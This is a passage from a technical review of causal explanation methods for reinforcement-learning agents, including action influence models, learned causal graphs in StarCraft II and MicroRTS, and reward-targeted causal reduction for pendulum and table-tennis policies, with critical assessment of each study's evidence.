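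Limiting the size of the tree lowers its accuracy in four environments, but never by more than 4 points. In CartPole, a tree with two leaves, and therefore only one test, predicts almost 97% of the agent's actions. In StarCraft II, the limited tree is 11 points more accurate than the unlimited one, probably because a tree that grows until each leaf contains only one action also fits accidental patterns in its training data.

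As with the earlier model, the results do not include how often each agent took each action, so the 97.4% in StarCraft II is hard to judge. Another problem is that the tree's training data come from the whole of the agent's training, including the period before it played well, so the tree may partly reflect behavior that the finished agent no longer shows.

### The study with 90 people

The 90-person study that repeated the comparison of causal explanations with none was mainly a test of distal explanations. Madumal and colleagues excluded 16 other people for reasons such as rushed or meaningless responses. The participants had little experience of StarCraft II, rating it at an average of 1.47 out of 5. They saw three scenarios built with the game:

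- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and tries to destroy the enemy's.
- In the rescue scenario, it uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home, with an armed unit for protection.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of a map. Together they put up a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant must take to a base.

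Every participant saw all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with distal explanations. The pairing of scenario and explanation varied, so that 30 people saw each combination. The procedure was otherwise much like that of the first study, with four predictions in each scenario. In the first two scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do next. In the collaborative scenario, they were asked "What would you do next?", and the right answer was the action that would best support the agent.

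The table shows the share of correct answers. The p-values come from t-tests that compare distal with causal explanations.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | < 0.001 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, although the rescue result (p = 0.010) would not remain significant after a strict correction for the nine comparisons. They were clearly better than the earlier causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the difference was more than one correct answer out of four. The smaller differences in the other two scenarios may be real, but groups of 30 are too small to establish them.

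Participants' ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42% gave distal explanations the highest rating for helping them understand, compared with 19% for causal explanations. The differences for completeness, detail and satisfaction were also significant. In the adversarial scenario, only the difference for sufficient detail was significant (56% against 40%), and in the rescue scenario none were.

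Madumal and colleagues do not establish why the collaborative scenario was different. They suggest it was much harder, but participants without explanations did even worse in the adversarial scenario. They also acknowledge that common sense may have helped people in the adversarial and rescue scenarios. Another possible reason is that each building in the collaborative task leads to the next, so knowing which later action the agent is working towards may be particularly useful to someone who has to help it.

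The collaborative result is good evidence that distal explanations can help people work with an agent, but weaker evidence that people understand the agent's policy. Participants did not have to predict the agent's choices, and they could have done well just by learning the correct building order.

The distal explanations included both the tree and the later action, so the study also cannot separate their effects. A fourth condition, with the tree but no later action, would have helped. The tree may have contributed little to the large gain in the collaborative scenario.

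### A model of the agent's choices

The tree adds evidence about when the agent acts. Suppose the agent had a bad habit of attacking with only three units. The earlier method would justify each attack by the enemy buildings it might destroy. A tree trained on this agent could reveal the habit, because the boundary for attacking would be at three units instead of 18. But the sentence template might still label three "optimal", and the program would still add the goals from the hand-drawn graph, so the explanation of what the agent is trying to achieve would still be an assumption.

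The evidence about when the agent acts is also indirect, because the tree is a surrogate for the agent's policy. Madumal and colleagues note that the surrogate is unnecessary if the agent's own policy is a decision tree. If the policy is a neural network, the tree can predict its actions correctly using a different variable from the one the network relies on. For example, if the number of units usually rises with the number of supply depots, a test on units may predict the agent's choices well even if the network responds mainly to depots.

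The tree also sometimes predicts the wrong action, in about 3% of cases in StarCraft II and 27% in LunarLander. The path to the action the agent actually took then contains conditions that were not true. The paper's example of a "why" answer has this problem. The agent builds a supply depot when it has 4 units and 1 barracks, but the published tree predicts building barracks in that state and a depot only when there are more than two barracks. This may just be a slip in the example, but a program could produce the same kind of explanation whenever the tree and the agent disagree. A simple safeguard would be to compare the tree's prediction with the agent's action first and give no explanation if they differ.

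"Why not" answers need a further check because they depend on the tree correctly predicting what the agent would do in a state that did not occur. As with the earlier model's contrasts, the researchers do not report testing the agent in the altered state, so the boundaries in the explanations remain predictions about the network's behaviour.

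## Causal graphs learned from an agent's experience

Madumal and colleagues drew their causal graphs by hand. Two later systems learn the graph from recordings of the agent's play. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Zhongwei Yu, Jingqing Ruan and Dengpeng Xing, 2023) presents a system that learns how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another. In both systems, a person still chooses the variables, and a program determines which to connect.

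### Finding the arrows

For each step of recorded play, Yu and colleagues treat the current state variables and the action as inputs. The outputs are the state variables at the next step and any other outcomes, such as whether a spacecraft crashed. Arrows can only run from inputs to outputs, so their direction is fixed and the program only has to decide whether each input has an arrow to each output.

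A correlation between two variables doesn't show that one causes the other. In Build-Marine, a StarCraft II exercise in which the player has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible, the number of supply depots rises with the game clock, but only because the agent keeps building depots. The program therefore uses a conditional independence test, which checks whether an input still helps to predict an output when all the other inputs are known. If we know how many depots there are now and that the agent is building more, the time on the clock doesn't help to predict the number of depots, so the graph has no arrow from the clock to the depots.

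*Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2018) introduced the test. It trains one decision tree to predict the output from all the inputs and another without the input being tested, then compares their errors on data not used to train either tree. After repeating this on several random splits of the data, it calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the input makes no difference. Yu and colleagues draw an arrow when the p-value is below a threshold of 0.05 for a spacecraft-landing task and 0.15 for Build-Marine. Raising the threshold adds arrows, which makes predictions more accurate but the graph harder to read.

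This procedure provably finds the correct arrows if the outputs do not influence one another within a step, the inputs include everything that affects the outputs, and every real dependence shows up in the data. Under these assumptions, the graph should be the same whichever policy produced the recordings.

In practice, the policy determines which dependences the tests can detect. If an agent always takes the same action in the same state, the action adds no information once we know the state, so the test finds no arrow from the action to anything. For the spacecraft, Yu and colleagues recorded 150,000 steps from a trained policy with added noise, but the tests still found no cause for the variable that records whether the craft has come to rest. They attribute this to the policy offering too few opportunities to observe the cause, which is plausible. They also conclude that coming to rest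 is not an important consideration for the agent, but this doesn't follow, because a shortage of data about a variable is not evidence that the agent ignores it. The agent also received a reward for coming to rest.

### From arrows to chains

The graph shows what affects each output across all actions. An explanation of one action needs only the arrows that matter for that action, so Yu and colleagues train a separate neural network for each output. The network receives the output's causes and adds up their contributions, using weights that depend on the action. Each state variable has a learned list of numbers, k, and the network converts the action into another list, q. The weight of state variable i is

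αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k · q))

where the sum runs over all the state variables that have an arrow to the output. The action itself gets the remaining weight. Suppose there are two such variables, and their products with q are 2 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.79 and 0.11, which leaves 0.11 for the action. With a cut-off of 0.2, the program would keep only the arrow from the first variable for this action. This gives each action its own set of arrows, as in Madumal and colleagues' action influence models.

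To explain a decision, the program simulates the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy. It draws the arrows for the action taken at each step and keeps every path that leads from the current state to a reward. In the first step, it leaves out any variable that the action cannot affect.

In the published example from Build-Marine, the agent builds supply depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11 while its money falls from 505 to 330. Over the next steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 to 6, and after four steps the agent has 6 marines and a reward of 6. A shorter version of the explanation mentions only the marines and the reward. To answer a "why not" question, the program reruns the simulation with a different first action and compares the two results.

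According to Yu and colleagues, the chain shows that the agent builds depots to unlock barracks and to provide enough supplies for marines. StarCraft II does require a depot before a player can build barracks, but one is enough, and this agent already had seven. Unlocking barracks therefore can't have been a good reason for building more, although supplying marines may have been. The method cannot detect this difference because its weights depend on the action and not on the state, so the arrow from depots to barracks is equally strong whether the agent has no depots or seven.

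### What the learned model gets right and wrong

Yu and colleagues tested their method's arrows in an artificial environment where the true dependences were known. It had five state variables and four possible actions, and some variables rose together without affecting each other. The method classified 99.3% of the dependences correctly, compared with 97.0% for separate independence tests for each action and 90.0% for the action-dependent weights without a causal graph. This is good evidence that the tests remove false arrows, though it comes from one small environment built for the purpose. Without the graph, the network made such an error in Build-Marine, giving the clock a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots. This would lead to the explanation that there will be four depots because the game time is 140.

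The tests can also miss real causal links. In StarCraft II, workers gather minerals, but the graph for Build-Marine has no arrow from the number of workers to money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent hadn't tried building extra workers often enough to reveal the connection.

The missing arrow misrepresents the game, but it may help explain the agent's behavior. In this experiment, the policy learned from play simulated by the causal model. If workers brought in no money in those simulations, the agent had little reason to learn to build them. The explanation therefore draws on a model that shaped the policy, which a model fitted afterwards does not do. It still doesn't describe the policy network's computation, because that network is separate from the causal model and doesn't use it to choose actions.

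Across four tasks, agents trained with a model restricted to the discovered arrows did about as well as agents trained with models that used every input. The paper does not include a study with people, so it doesn't show whether the chains help anyone understand an agent.

The method also needs someone to supply the variables. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds, and Yu and colleagues reduced them to six, namely the clock, money, and the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and depots. Much of the risk that used to come from choosing the arrows now comes from choosing the variables, because leaving out a common cause can produce false arrows.

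Adding variables increases the computation needed to learn the graph. With n variables there are about n² possible arrows, and testing each one also takes more computation as n grows. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reduces the computation by assuming that objects of the same type follow the same rules. In a battle between two marines and three zerglings (enemy units), for example, each unit has a health, a position and an action. Testing each unit separately means checking 15 inputs against 10 outputs, or 150 possible arrows. Testing by type requires 36 checks, however many units join the battle. A person must still specify the types and their properties.

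### Graphs of unit counts

Zhang and colleagues argue that tying every arrow to an action produces trivial explanations when an agent commands many units at once. Only attacking units can destroy an enemy base, so an arrow from attackers to the base adds little to what viewers can see by watching. CausalXRL therefore searches for effects between strategic quantities.

Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce three kinds of fighter. Heavy units do 4 points of damage to a neighbouring unit, Light units do 2, and Ranged units do 1 but can hit targets up to three squares away. The map has 16 × 16 squares with 27 features each, so a full description of the state contains 6,912 numbers. Experts reduced this to counts of each type of unit on each side, such as the agent's Ranged units or the enemy's barracks. The agent plays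 blue against a red bot that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

The program replays recorded games and saves the counts whenever one of them changes. It then estimates the effect of every count on every other. To estimate the effect of blue barracks on blue Ranged units, for example, it trains a model to predict how the number of Ranged units will change by the next saved state, given the number of barracks, all the other counts and the time elapsed. The model, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), adds together many small decision trees and produces a range of plausible predictions. The program makes two predictions, changing only the number of barracks, and the difference between them is the estimated effect. If the model predicts 0.5 more Ranged units with the higher number of barracks and 0.2 more with the lower, the estimated effect is 0.3.

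An arrow goes into the graph if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above zero or all below it. A range from −0.1 to 0.5 would not qualify because it includes zero. The global graph covers the recorded games as a whole, while a local graph covers one game state, using the same rule and trained models. Each arrow in a local graph is labeled with the average estimated effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as conservative and show how the global graph changes when it is looser or stricter. Tightening it from 90% to 95% removes five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units. Both effects are real, since only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavy units. The first arrow probably disappears because a player usually has one base throughout the game, so the recordings contain little evidence of what a second would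 do. A missing arrow in these graphs is therefore not evidence that there is no effect.

### Barracks, Ranged and Heavy

In the paper's worked example, a blue worker is building barracks while red, which built its barracks earlier, is already producing a Heavy unit. The local graph for this moment contains the chain

blue barracks → blue Ranged units → red Heavy units

The first arrow is positive and the second is negative, so more barracks should lead to more Ranged units, which should lead to fewer enemy Heavy units. Blue Heavy units also have a negative arrow to red Heavy units. Blue Ranged and blue Heavy units have negative arrows to each other, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in what the agent produces.

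They note that the arrow from blue Ranged units is stronger than the one from blue Heavy units (−0.88 against −0.55), and conclude that the chain through Ranged units is a promising strategy. From the context, these numbers appear to belong to the two arrows of the trade-off. If so, the numbers measure how much each type crowds out the other in blue's army, not which is better at destroying red's Heavy units. The trade-off is also one of the less certain findings, because both its arrows disappear from the global graph under the 99% rule.

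As confirmation, Zhang and colleagues report that a Ranged unit from the new barracks later destroyed a red Heavy unit. They also simulated a game in which blue produced more Heavy units, and one of these destroyed a red Heavy unit too. The simulation is a real intervention, which few studies of this kind attempt. But one kill in one game is weak evidence, because both types are designed to destroy enemy units. It cannot confirm the size of either effect or show that Ranged units were the better choice. A stronger test would replay the same position many times, with and without an extra unit, and compare the average number of red Heavy units left.

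The graph in this example describes more than the agent's own behaviour. The number of red Heavy units depends on the rules of combat, the agent's decisions and the red bot's decisions. An arrow between two counts reflects all three, so it could change if the agent faced a different opponent.

### Predicting actions

To test whether the local graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 games in each of four environments and added the agent's action to the graph as a variable. The program predicted the action from the variables with arrows pointing to it, giving more weight to stronger arrows. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear model and a decision tree. It also compares the time CausalXRL took to build its global graph with the times for PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that use independence tests.

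| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time: PC / FCI / CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 / 0.8 / 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 / 5.1 / 0.3 s |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 / 8.7 / 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 / 7.4 / 0.5 s |

CausalXRL does better than the decision tree in every environment except CartPole, with the largest gain in MicroRTS-Lite. However, the test covers only states in which the local graph contains at least one arrow to the action. In other states the method has no explanation for the action, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how common these are. The comparison also favours CausalXRL because BART, which combines many trees, is generally a stronger predictor than a single tree. An ordinary BART model with access to all the variables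 would have been a better baseline, since it would have shown whether the causal graph contributes anything. CausalXRL's graphs include the action, unlike the graphs of unit counts in the worked example.

The relative time savings are large, but the slowest method needed only 23 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that methods based on independence tests become impractical as the number of variables grows. This is a fair criticism of PC and FCI, because the number of tests they need grows very quickly in the worst case. It applies less to the causal world model, which performs one test for each possible arrow, just as CausalXRL fits one model for each. The timing experiment did not include the causal world model.

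In their survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a causal explanation method against random numbers. They trained a model to predict the next state in CartPole and LunarLander, and scored each variable's importance by how strongly a small change in it altered the prediction. The variance of these scores between similar states averaged 0.013, 82% lower than the 0.075 for random scores. They present this as evidence that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, although random scores are a weak baseline.

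Almost any method would pass this test. Random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so the baseline's 0.075 is roughly what chance produces. A program that always named the pole's angle as the most important variable would have a variance of zero, whatever the agent was doing. The comparison does not include a correlational method, so it cannot show that causal explanations are better than correlational ones. The scores also come from a model of the environment, not from the policy, so they would be the same for an expert agent and a poor one that took the same action in the same state.

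### Eight expert players

Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalXRL with eight people who had each played real-time strategy games for more than seven years. Each participant answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen in MicroRTS, with a different set for each of two conditions. In one condition they saw the local causal graph, and in the other they could look back through earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output. With the graph, 8 of 8 answers were correct, compared with 4 of 8 without it.

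The totals suggest that each person answered one question per condition, although the paper does not state this. If so, four people were right both times and four were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, the chance that all four people whose results differed would do better in the same condition is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, so the difference is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for such comparisons and call its results exploratory.

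The questions may also have favoured the graph. One of the two published examples asks which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. A participant could answer by following an arrow, without understanding why the agent acts as it does.

Participants rated the local graphs highly, averaging 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand and 4.75 for consistency with the agent's strategies. The paper gives no matching ratings for SHAP values, so it is unclear how much of this approval is specific to causal graphs. Even experts could find the graphs confusing. One participant at first thought the two negative arrows between Ranged and Heavy units were a contradiction, and recognised the trade-off only after the experimenter explained it.

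### Whether the arrows are causal

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "human-interpretable causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior" and say they do not aim to recover the agent's internal reasoning, which is a sensible limit. The summary for general readers on the conference page for *CausalXRL* is less careful, claiming that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". But even as descriptions of behaviour, the graphs are causal only if they correctly predict what would happen when someone changes one of the counts.

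That depends on there being no hidden confounders. Zhang and colleagues assume this because their variables, they argue, include everything relevant about the state. The assumption is hard to accept for MicroRTS, because unit counts leave out the units' positions and health and each player's resources. A player with plenty of resources can afford both barracks and Ranged units, so resources are a likely confounder. Positions could be another. If the agent tends to build Ranged units when its army has already surrounded the enemy, Red's Heavy units would soon die anyway, but the model would attribute their deaths to the Ranged units. Zhang and colleagues included the elapsed time because leaving it out could create false arrows, and the same reasoning applies to resources and positions.

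A causal graph learned from one policy's data can be wrong even if every relevant variable is recorded. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, demonstrate this with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour. Once trained, it takes a different route to the matching goal for each signal, so arriving at the green goal always earns 1 point in its recorded games. If someone placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, it would sometimes earn 1 point and sometimes lose 1. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding because the agent's policy creates the link between its location and the correct goal.

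An independence test on those recordings would miss the arrow from the signal to the reward, since the agent's location already reveals the signal. The agents made a similar mistake. Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from its current policy's play. When a patch of ice was added that pushed the agents from one route to the other, they could no longer choose the correct goal. Replacing 20% of their actions with random ones during training prevented this in the maze, but random noise was not enough in another task. The experiments used only small grid worlds, but *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies that report evidence of policy confounding.

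More varied play should therefore produce more reliable graphs. The Build-Marine recordings came from all of training, while the policy was still changing, and the spacecraft recordings included noise. CausalXRL learns from games played by trained agents, which is reasonable for describing what they normally do but a weak basis for predicting what would happen if an agent built more Heavy units than usual. Zhang and colleagues recommend the local graphs for this kind of question. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) disturbs the agent's actions at random and measures the consequences instead of relying on logged play.

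## Perturbing actions to find what makes a policy succeed or fail

Anyone who learns a causal graph from unperturbed play can mistake the agent's habits for facts about its world. Kekić and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, instead add small random changes to an agent's actions during a task and measure the effect on its total reward. Their method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, uses the results to identify which patterns of movement make some attempts succeed and others fail.

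It builds on *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023), which presents a method for condensing a complicated simulation into a few causes of one chosen outcome. In one example, the simulation tracks every mass in a set connected by springs, but the centre of mass is enough to describe how the system moves as a whole. For an agent, the outcome is the total reward, and the method looks for a single quantity, calculated from everything that happened, that accounts for it.

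### Nudging every action

At each step, the policy picks an action Aₜ. Before sending it to the environment, the program adds a small random number δAₜ, which is as likely to be negative as positive. This is the same kind of intervention as adding one worker in the toy strategy game. The policy then receives the new state and reacts as usual.

Because the shifts are random, they are unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, such as the starting position. If attempts with a stronger push at step 40 earn more reward on average over enough repetitions, the push must be the cause.

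One of the test tasks is Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must rock it back and forth first. At each step the agent receives the reward

−(θ² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²)

where θ is the angle from upright and torque is the turning force the agent applies. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, lasts 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues shift the actions in the first 75 steps and count the reward over the remaining 125, so the shifts always come before the outcome.

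They drew 100,000 random sequences of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. The explanation therefore required 10 million episodes, or 2 billion steps, about 2,000 times the 1 million steps used to train the policy. Running that many steps is feasible in a simulator but not on most real machines.

The shifts must be large enough for their effects to stand out from the ordinary differences between episodes, but small enough that the agent still behaves much as it normally does. Kekić and colleagues measured the average reward at several shift sizes and chose the size at which performance began to drop noticeably.

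### Reducing an episode to one cause

The method treats a whole episode as a large structural causal model, with a variable for every state feature, action and reward at every step. The policy and the simulator supply the equations, which don't have to be written out because the program can run them.

The reduced model has only two variables. Y is the total reward, which the researchers choose in advance, and Z is a cause that the program learns:

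Z = W₁ + ω(i)  
Y = αZ + W₀

W₁ and W₀ are normally distributed background variables, α is the strength of the effect, and i is the list of shifts. The map τ calculates Z from an episode's states and actions, and the map ω converts the list of shifts into a single shift of Z.

Suppose an episode consists of two pushes, and the reward is their sum plus some luck. The policy makes a first push of 2 and then a second push of 4 minus half the first, which is 3. τ adds the two pushes, so Z is 5. If the program shifts the first push by 0.4, to 2.4, the policy makes a second push of 2.8 and Z becomes 5.2. So ω has to turn a shift of 0.4 in the first push into a shift of 0.2 in Z. A shift in the second push changes Z by the full amount, because no later push offsets it.

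This is why the method needs two maps. In the example, τ gives both pushes equal weight, while ω gives the first push half the weight of the second. A person would use τ to see what successful episodes look like and ω to see how changing the actions would affect the result.

The example also contains the method's central requirement, interventional consistency. One way to obtain Z is to intervene in the simulator and then summarise the episode with τ, which gives 5.2. Another is to summarise the undisturbed episode, which gives 5, and then intervene on the summary by adding ω(i), which is 0.2. If the reduced model is a good one, both routes lead to the same result for every intervention. Real episodes vary, so the program compares whole distributions of Y and Z:

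L = E [ D( P_τ⁽ⁱ⁾(Y, Z) ‖ P_H^(ω(i))(Y, Z) ) ]

The distribution on the left comes from running the simulator with the shifts i and applying τ. The one on the right comes from the reduced model with the shift ω(i). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and E is the average over the random shifts. Training adjusts τ, ω and the reduced model to minimize this consistency loss.

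D is difficult to calculate exactly, so in practice the loss compares only the means, variances and covariance of Y and Z. A flexible τ can therefore produce values of Z that have the right mean and variance but form several separate clusters, which would make Z hard to interpret. To discourage this, Kekić and colleagues add a second term that penalises Z when its distribution departs from a single bell curve. In tests on small artificial models, this term helped substantially when the shifts were weak compared with the background noise, and hardly at all otherwise. It probably matters for the agents, because their shifts are deliberately small.

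### Maps that a person can read

If τ were a neural network, it would need an explanation of its own. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the conference slides, describes the alternative as a middle ground between a linear map and full flexibility. Each variable at each time step makes a separate contribution to Z, and τ adds the contributions together. With several bumps per variable and step, the formula is

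τ(X) = Σ w · exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² )

Each term is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve centred on the value μ. It contributes almost its full weight w when the variable's value x is close to μ, and almost nothing when x is far away. The researchers fix the centres and widths, and the program learns only the weights. For Pendulum, they use 128 kernels per variable and time step, spread evenly over the range of values in the data.

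A reader can then view τ as a set of coloured charts, one for each variable, with time on the horizontal axis and the variable's value on the vertical axis. Red marks values that raise Z at that moment, and blue marks values that lower it. The map ω has the same form, except that its vertical axis shows the size of the shift.

The earlier linear method allows only one weight per variable and time step, so a higher value must always be better or always be worse. It therefore cannot represent that a pendulum is best upright and worse when it leans either way.

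The new form is restricted too. It adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent cases where the right value of one variable depends on the value of another, such as an arm movement that is correct for a fast ball but wrong for a slow one.

### How far the uniqueness result goes

If several summaries fit the data equally well, the choice of explanation would be arbitrary. Kekić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only one summary is perfectly consistent, apart from changes of scale and zero point like those between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The conditions are that noise and shifts simply add to the variables that make up Z, that Z has some effect on Y, and that the two routes agree for every possible combination of shifts.

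The proof starts with two summaries that are both perfectly consistent. Both have the same average under every intervention, so the difference between them averages to zero over the noise, wherever the shifts centre it. Averaging over noise is like blurring a picture. The proof assumes that the noise's Fourier transform is never zero, which ensures that only a blank picture stays blank when blurred. The difference is therefore zero everywhere, and the two summaries are the same.

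The theorem does not guarantee that a perfectly consistent summary exists. Kekić and colleagues prove existence only for a narrow class of models, in which the noise is normally distributed and affects the outcome linearly. Pendulum's reward depends on the square of the angle, so there is no particular reason to expect a perfectly consistent summary there.

The experiments on agents also do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires shifts to every variable that τ uses and the program shifts only actions. In table tennis, for instance, τ includes the ball's position, and no change to the robot's muscles can alter the ball's flight before the racket touches it.

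Any real experiment also uses a limited number of shifts. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* provides a guarantee for that case only when the maps are linear. Kekić and colleagues could not derive an equivalent for nonlinear maps. They suspect that if the shifts don't cover the whole possible range, infinitely many different summaries can bring the consistency loss to zero. Their abstract describes the theorem as "ensuring learned explanations reflect meaningful causal patterns", which is too strong for the agents they study.

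They tested the training procedure on ten artificial causal models, each with nine causes and one outcome, built to satisfy the conditions for an exact summary. The loss fell almost to zero and both maps converged to the known solution, which is good evidence that the loss and the training work as intended. But the maps were neural networks with about 12 million parameters in total, not the readable sums of bumps, and each model received 10 million different interventions, a hundred times as many as the pendulum. The test therefore does not establish how accurate the charts for the agents are.

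### Two pendulum policies

Kekić and colleagues analysed two trained pendulum policies. The τ charts for Policy A contain two distinct paths. Pendulums that start on the right and swing clockwise have high values of Z, while those that start on the left and swing counterclockwise have low values. This is surprising because the task is symmetric. Pendulums are equally likely to start on either side, and mirroring both the starting position and the torques would earn the same reward.

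A simple comparison confirms the difference. In the slides by Kekić and colleagues, the average reward was −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, with a standard error of 0.04 for each. The gap of 2.37 points is too large relative to these errors to be plausibly due to chance. It is small in practice, though, at about a quarter of the π² (about 9.9) points the agent loses for each step it hangs straight down.

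Unlike the StarCraft II chains, this finding is about the agent. The environment treats both sides alike, so the asymmetry must come from the policy. Confirming it didn't require perturbations, though. Sorting ordinary episodes by starting side would have shown the same gap, so the method contributed the idea of making that comparison.

Policy B has a different fault, and the ω chart is more useful here. It indicates that shifting the torque in the negative direction would raise the reward, particularly towards the end of the 75 steps. The researchers examined the episodes and found that the policy often lets the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then applies positive torque to bring it round in a full circle. They conclude that more negative torque at the top would prevent this.

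The general recommendation has direct experimental support, because the data include many episodes in which the program shifted the torque that way. The researchers added the words "at the top" based on their own examination. The map ω takes the shifts and their timing as inputs, not the pendulum's position, so researchers can use it to recommend more negative torque at step 60 but not whenever the pendulum is upright. To test the more specific remedy, they could add negative torque only near the top and compare the rewards.

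The linear method also detected that Policy B needed more negative torque, but it missed Policy A's asymmetry, which the more flexible method found.

### A robot that swings too early

The harder task is a simulation of a real table-tennis robot, an arm with four joints and eight air-powered artificial muscles. A ball gun launches balls at the arm, and the policy must return them to a target in the middle of the opponent's side by adjusting the pressure in the muscles. A ball that lands on the target earns 1 point, and the reward falls with distance from the target to a minimum of −0.2. If the robot misses the ball, it loses points according to the smallest distance between the racket and the ball.

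The chart for the joint that provides most of the swing has two important regions. In good episodes, the arm moves back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, while in bad ones it moves forward too early. The charts for the ball also indicate that the robot has more trouble with balls that travel towards the outside edge of the table or bounce close to the net.

As a check, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above it than below it, and more passed on the side towards the outside of the table. This fits the charts for two other joints, where good results go with a high racket held further out and bad results with a low racket close to the robot's base.

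The check supports the finding about racket position better than the others. It includes only misses, so it cannot show that wide balls are harder to hit, which would require comparing the robot's miss rates for wide and central balls. An easy ball can also pass outside the racket because the arm moved too far in. The plot doesn't show timing either, so the early swing, the most interesting finding, remains unchecked.

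The claim about timing has another weakness, because whether a swing is early depends on when the ball arrives, which varies between launches. Since τ adds up separate contributions, it can relate the arm's position only to the time step, not to the ball in the same episode. Having the arm far forward at step 80 may be a mistake on average but right for a fast ball. Replaying the same launches with the swing delayed by a few steps would be a straightforward test.

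The right-hand side of the charts may show the result of an episode instead of its cause. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but continues until about step 130 after a miss. The method needs episodes of equal length, so the researchers fill the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. From about step 100 onwards, a row of zeros therefore means that the robot has already hit the ball. This problem affects the evidence for the early swing less, because that evidence comes from before contact.

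For comparison, the linear method correctly identified the moments just before and during contact as the most important, but it could not identify which positions of the arm or ball were good or bad at those moments.

### Explaining rewards without explaining choices

The conference version of Kekić and colleagues' paper covers the same kinds of experiment as their July 2025 preprint. According to an online summary, it adds the linear method to the test on artificial models, where that method's loss settles higher than the nonlinear method's. The preprint already applied both methods to the pendulum and the robot. These comparisons help to judge the nonlinear extension, but they don't establish whether the method finds faults that a video summary or a decision tree would miss.

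The preprint, conference abstract and slides report no study with people. The researchers interpreted the charts themselves, and they knew the robot well. Table tennis has about 30 variables (joint angles and velocities, muscle pressures, the ball's position and velocity, and the actions), each with its own chart. It is an open question whether an engineer who had not built the system could find the early swing among them.

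Someone also has to choose variables that readers can interpret. Even for the pendulum, Kekić and colleagues replaced the coordinates in the agent's input with the angle, which is more natural for a reader. A chart for one pixel of a video game would be useless, and they suggest that agents that learn from images would first need a program to pick out the objects. They also expect that the method could work for agents that choose from a fixed list of moves, by shifting the numbers that determine each move's probability, but they have not tried it.

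Small shifts in actions show only what happens close to the current policy. If a pendulum policy never built up enough momentum to reach the top, slight changes in torque would rarely get it there. The charts would show how to do slightly better while hanging near the bottom, but not that a completely different way of swinging works. The method is better for finding flaws in a competent policy than for finding out what an incompetent one should have learned.

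Within that range, it has a clear advantage over action influence models, which would explain Policy B's positive torque as a way to get the pendulum upright. Kekić and colleagues could identify the same behaviour as a mistake because they measured rewards. But measuring how a mistake affects the reward doesn't explain why the agent makes it. Policy A may do worse from the left because its network reacts differently to positive and negative angles, or because it estimates speed incorrectly in one direction. The analysis can't distinguish between these causes because it uses only the states, actions and rewards.

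## Testing an agent's reasons by changing its world or its network

To find out why a pendulum policy does worse from the left, an analyst has to suggest a cause and test it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, describes how to run such tests by changing the world around a trained agent. The method treats the agent as a black box, so the analyst doesn't need to look at its network.

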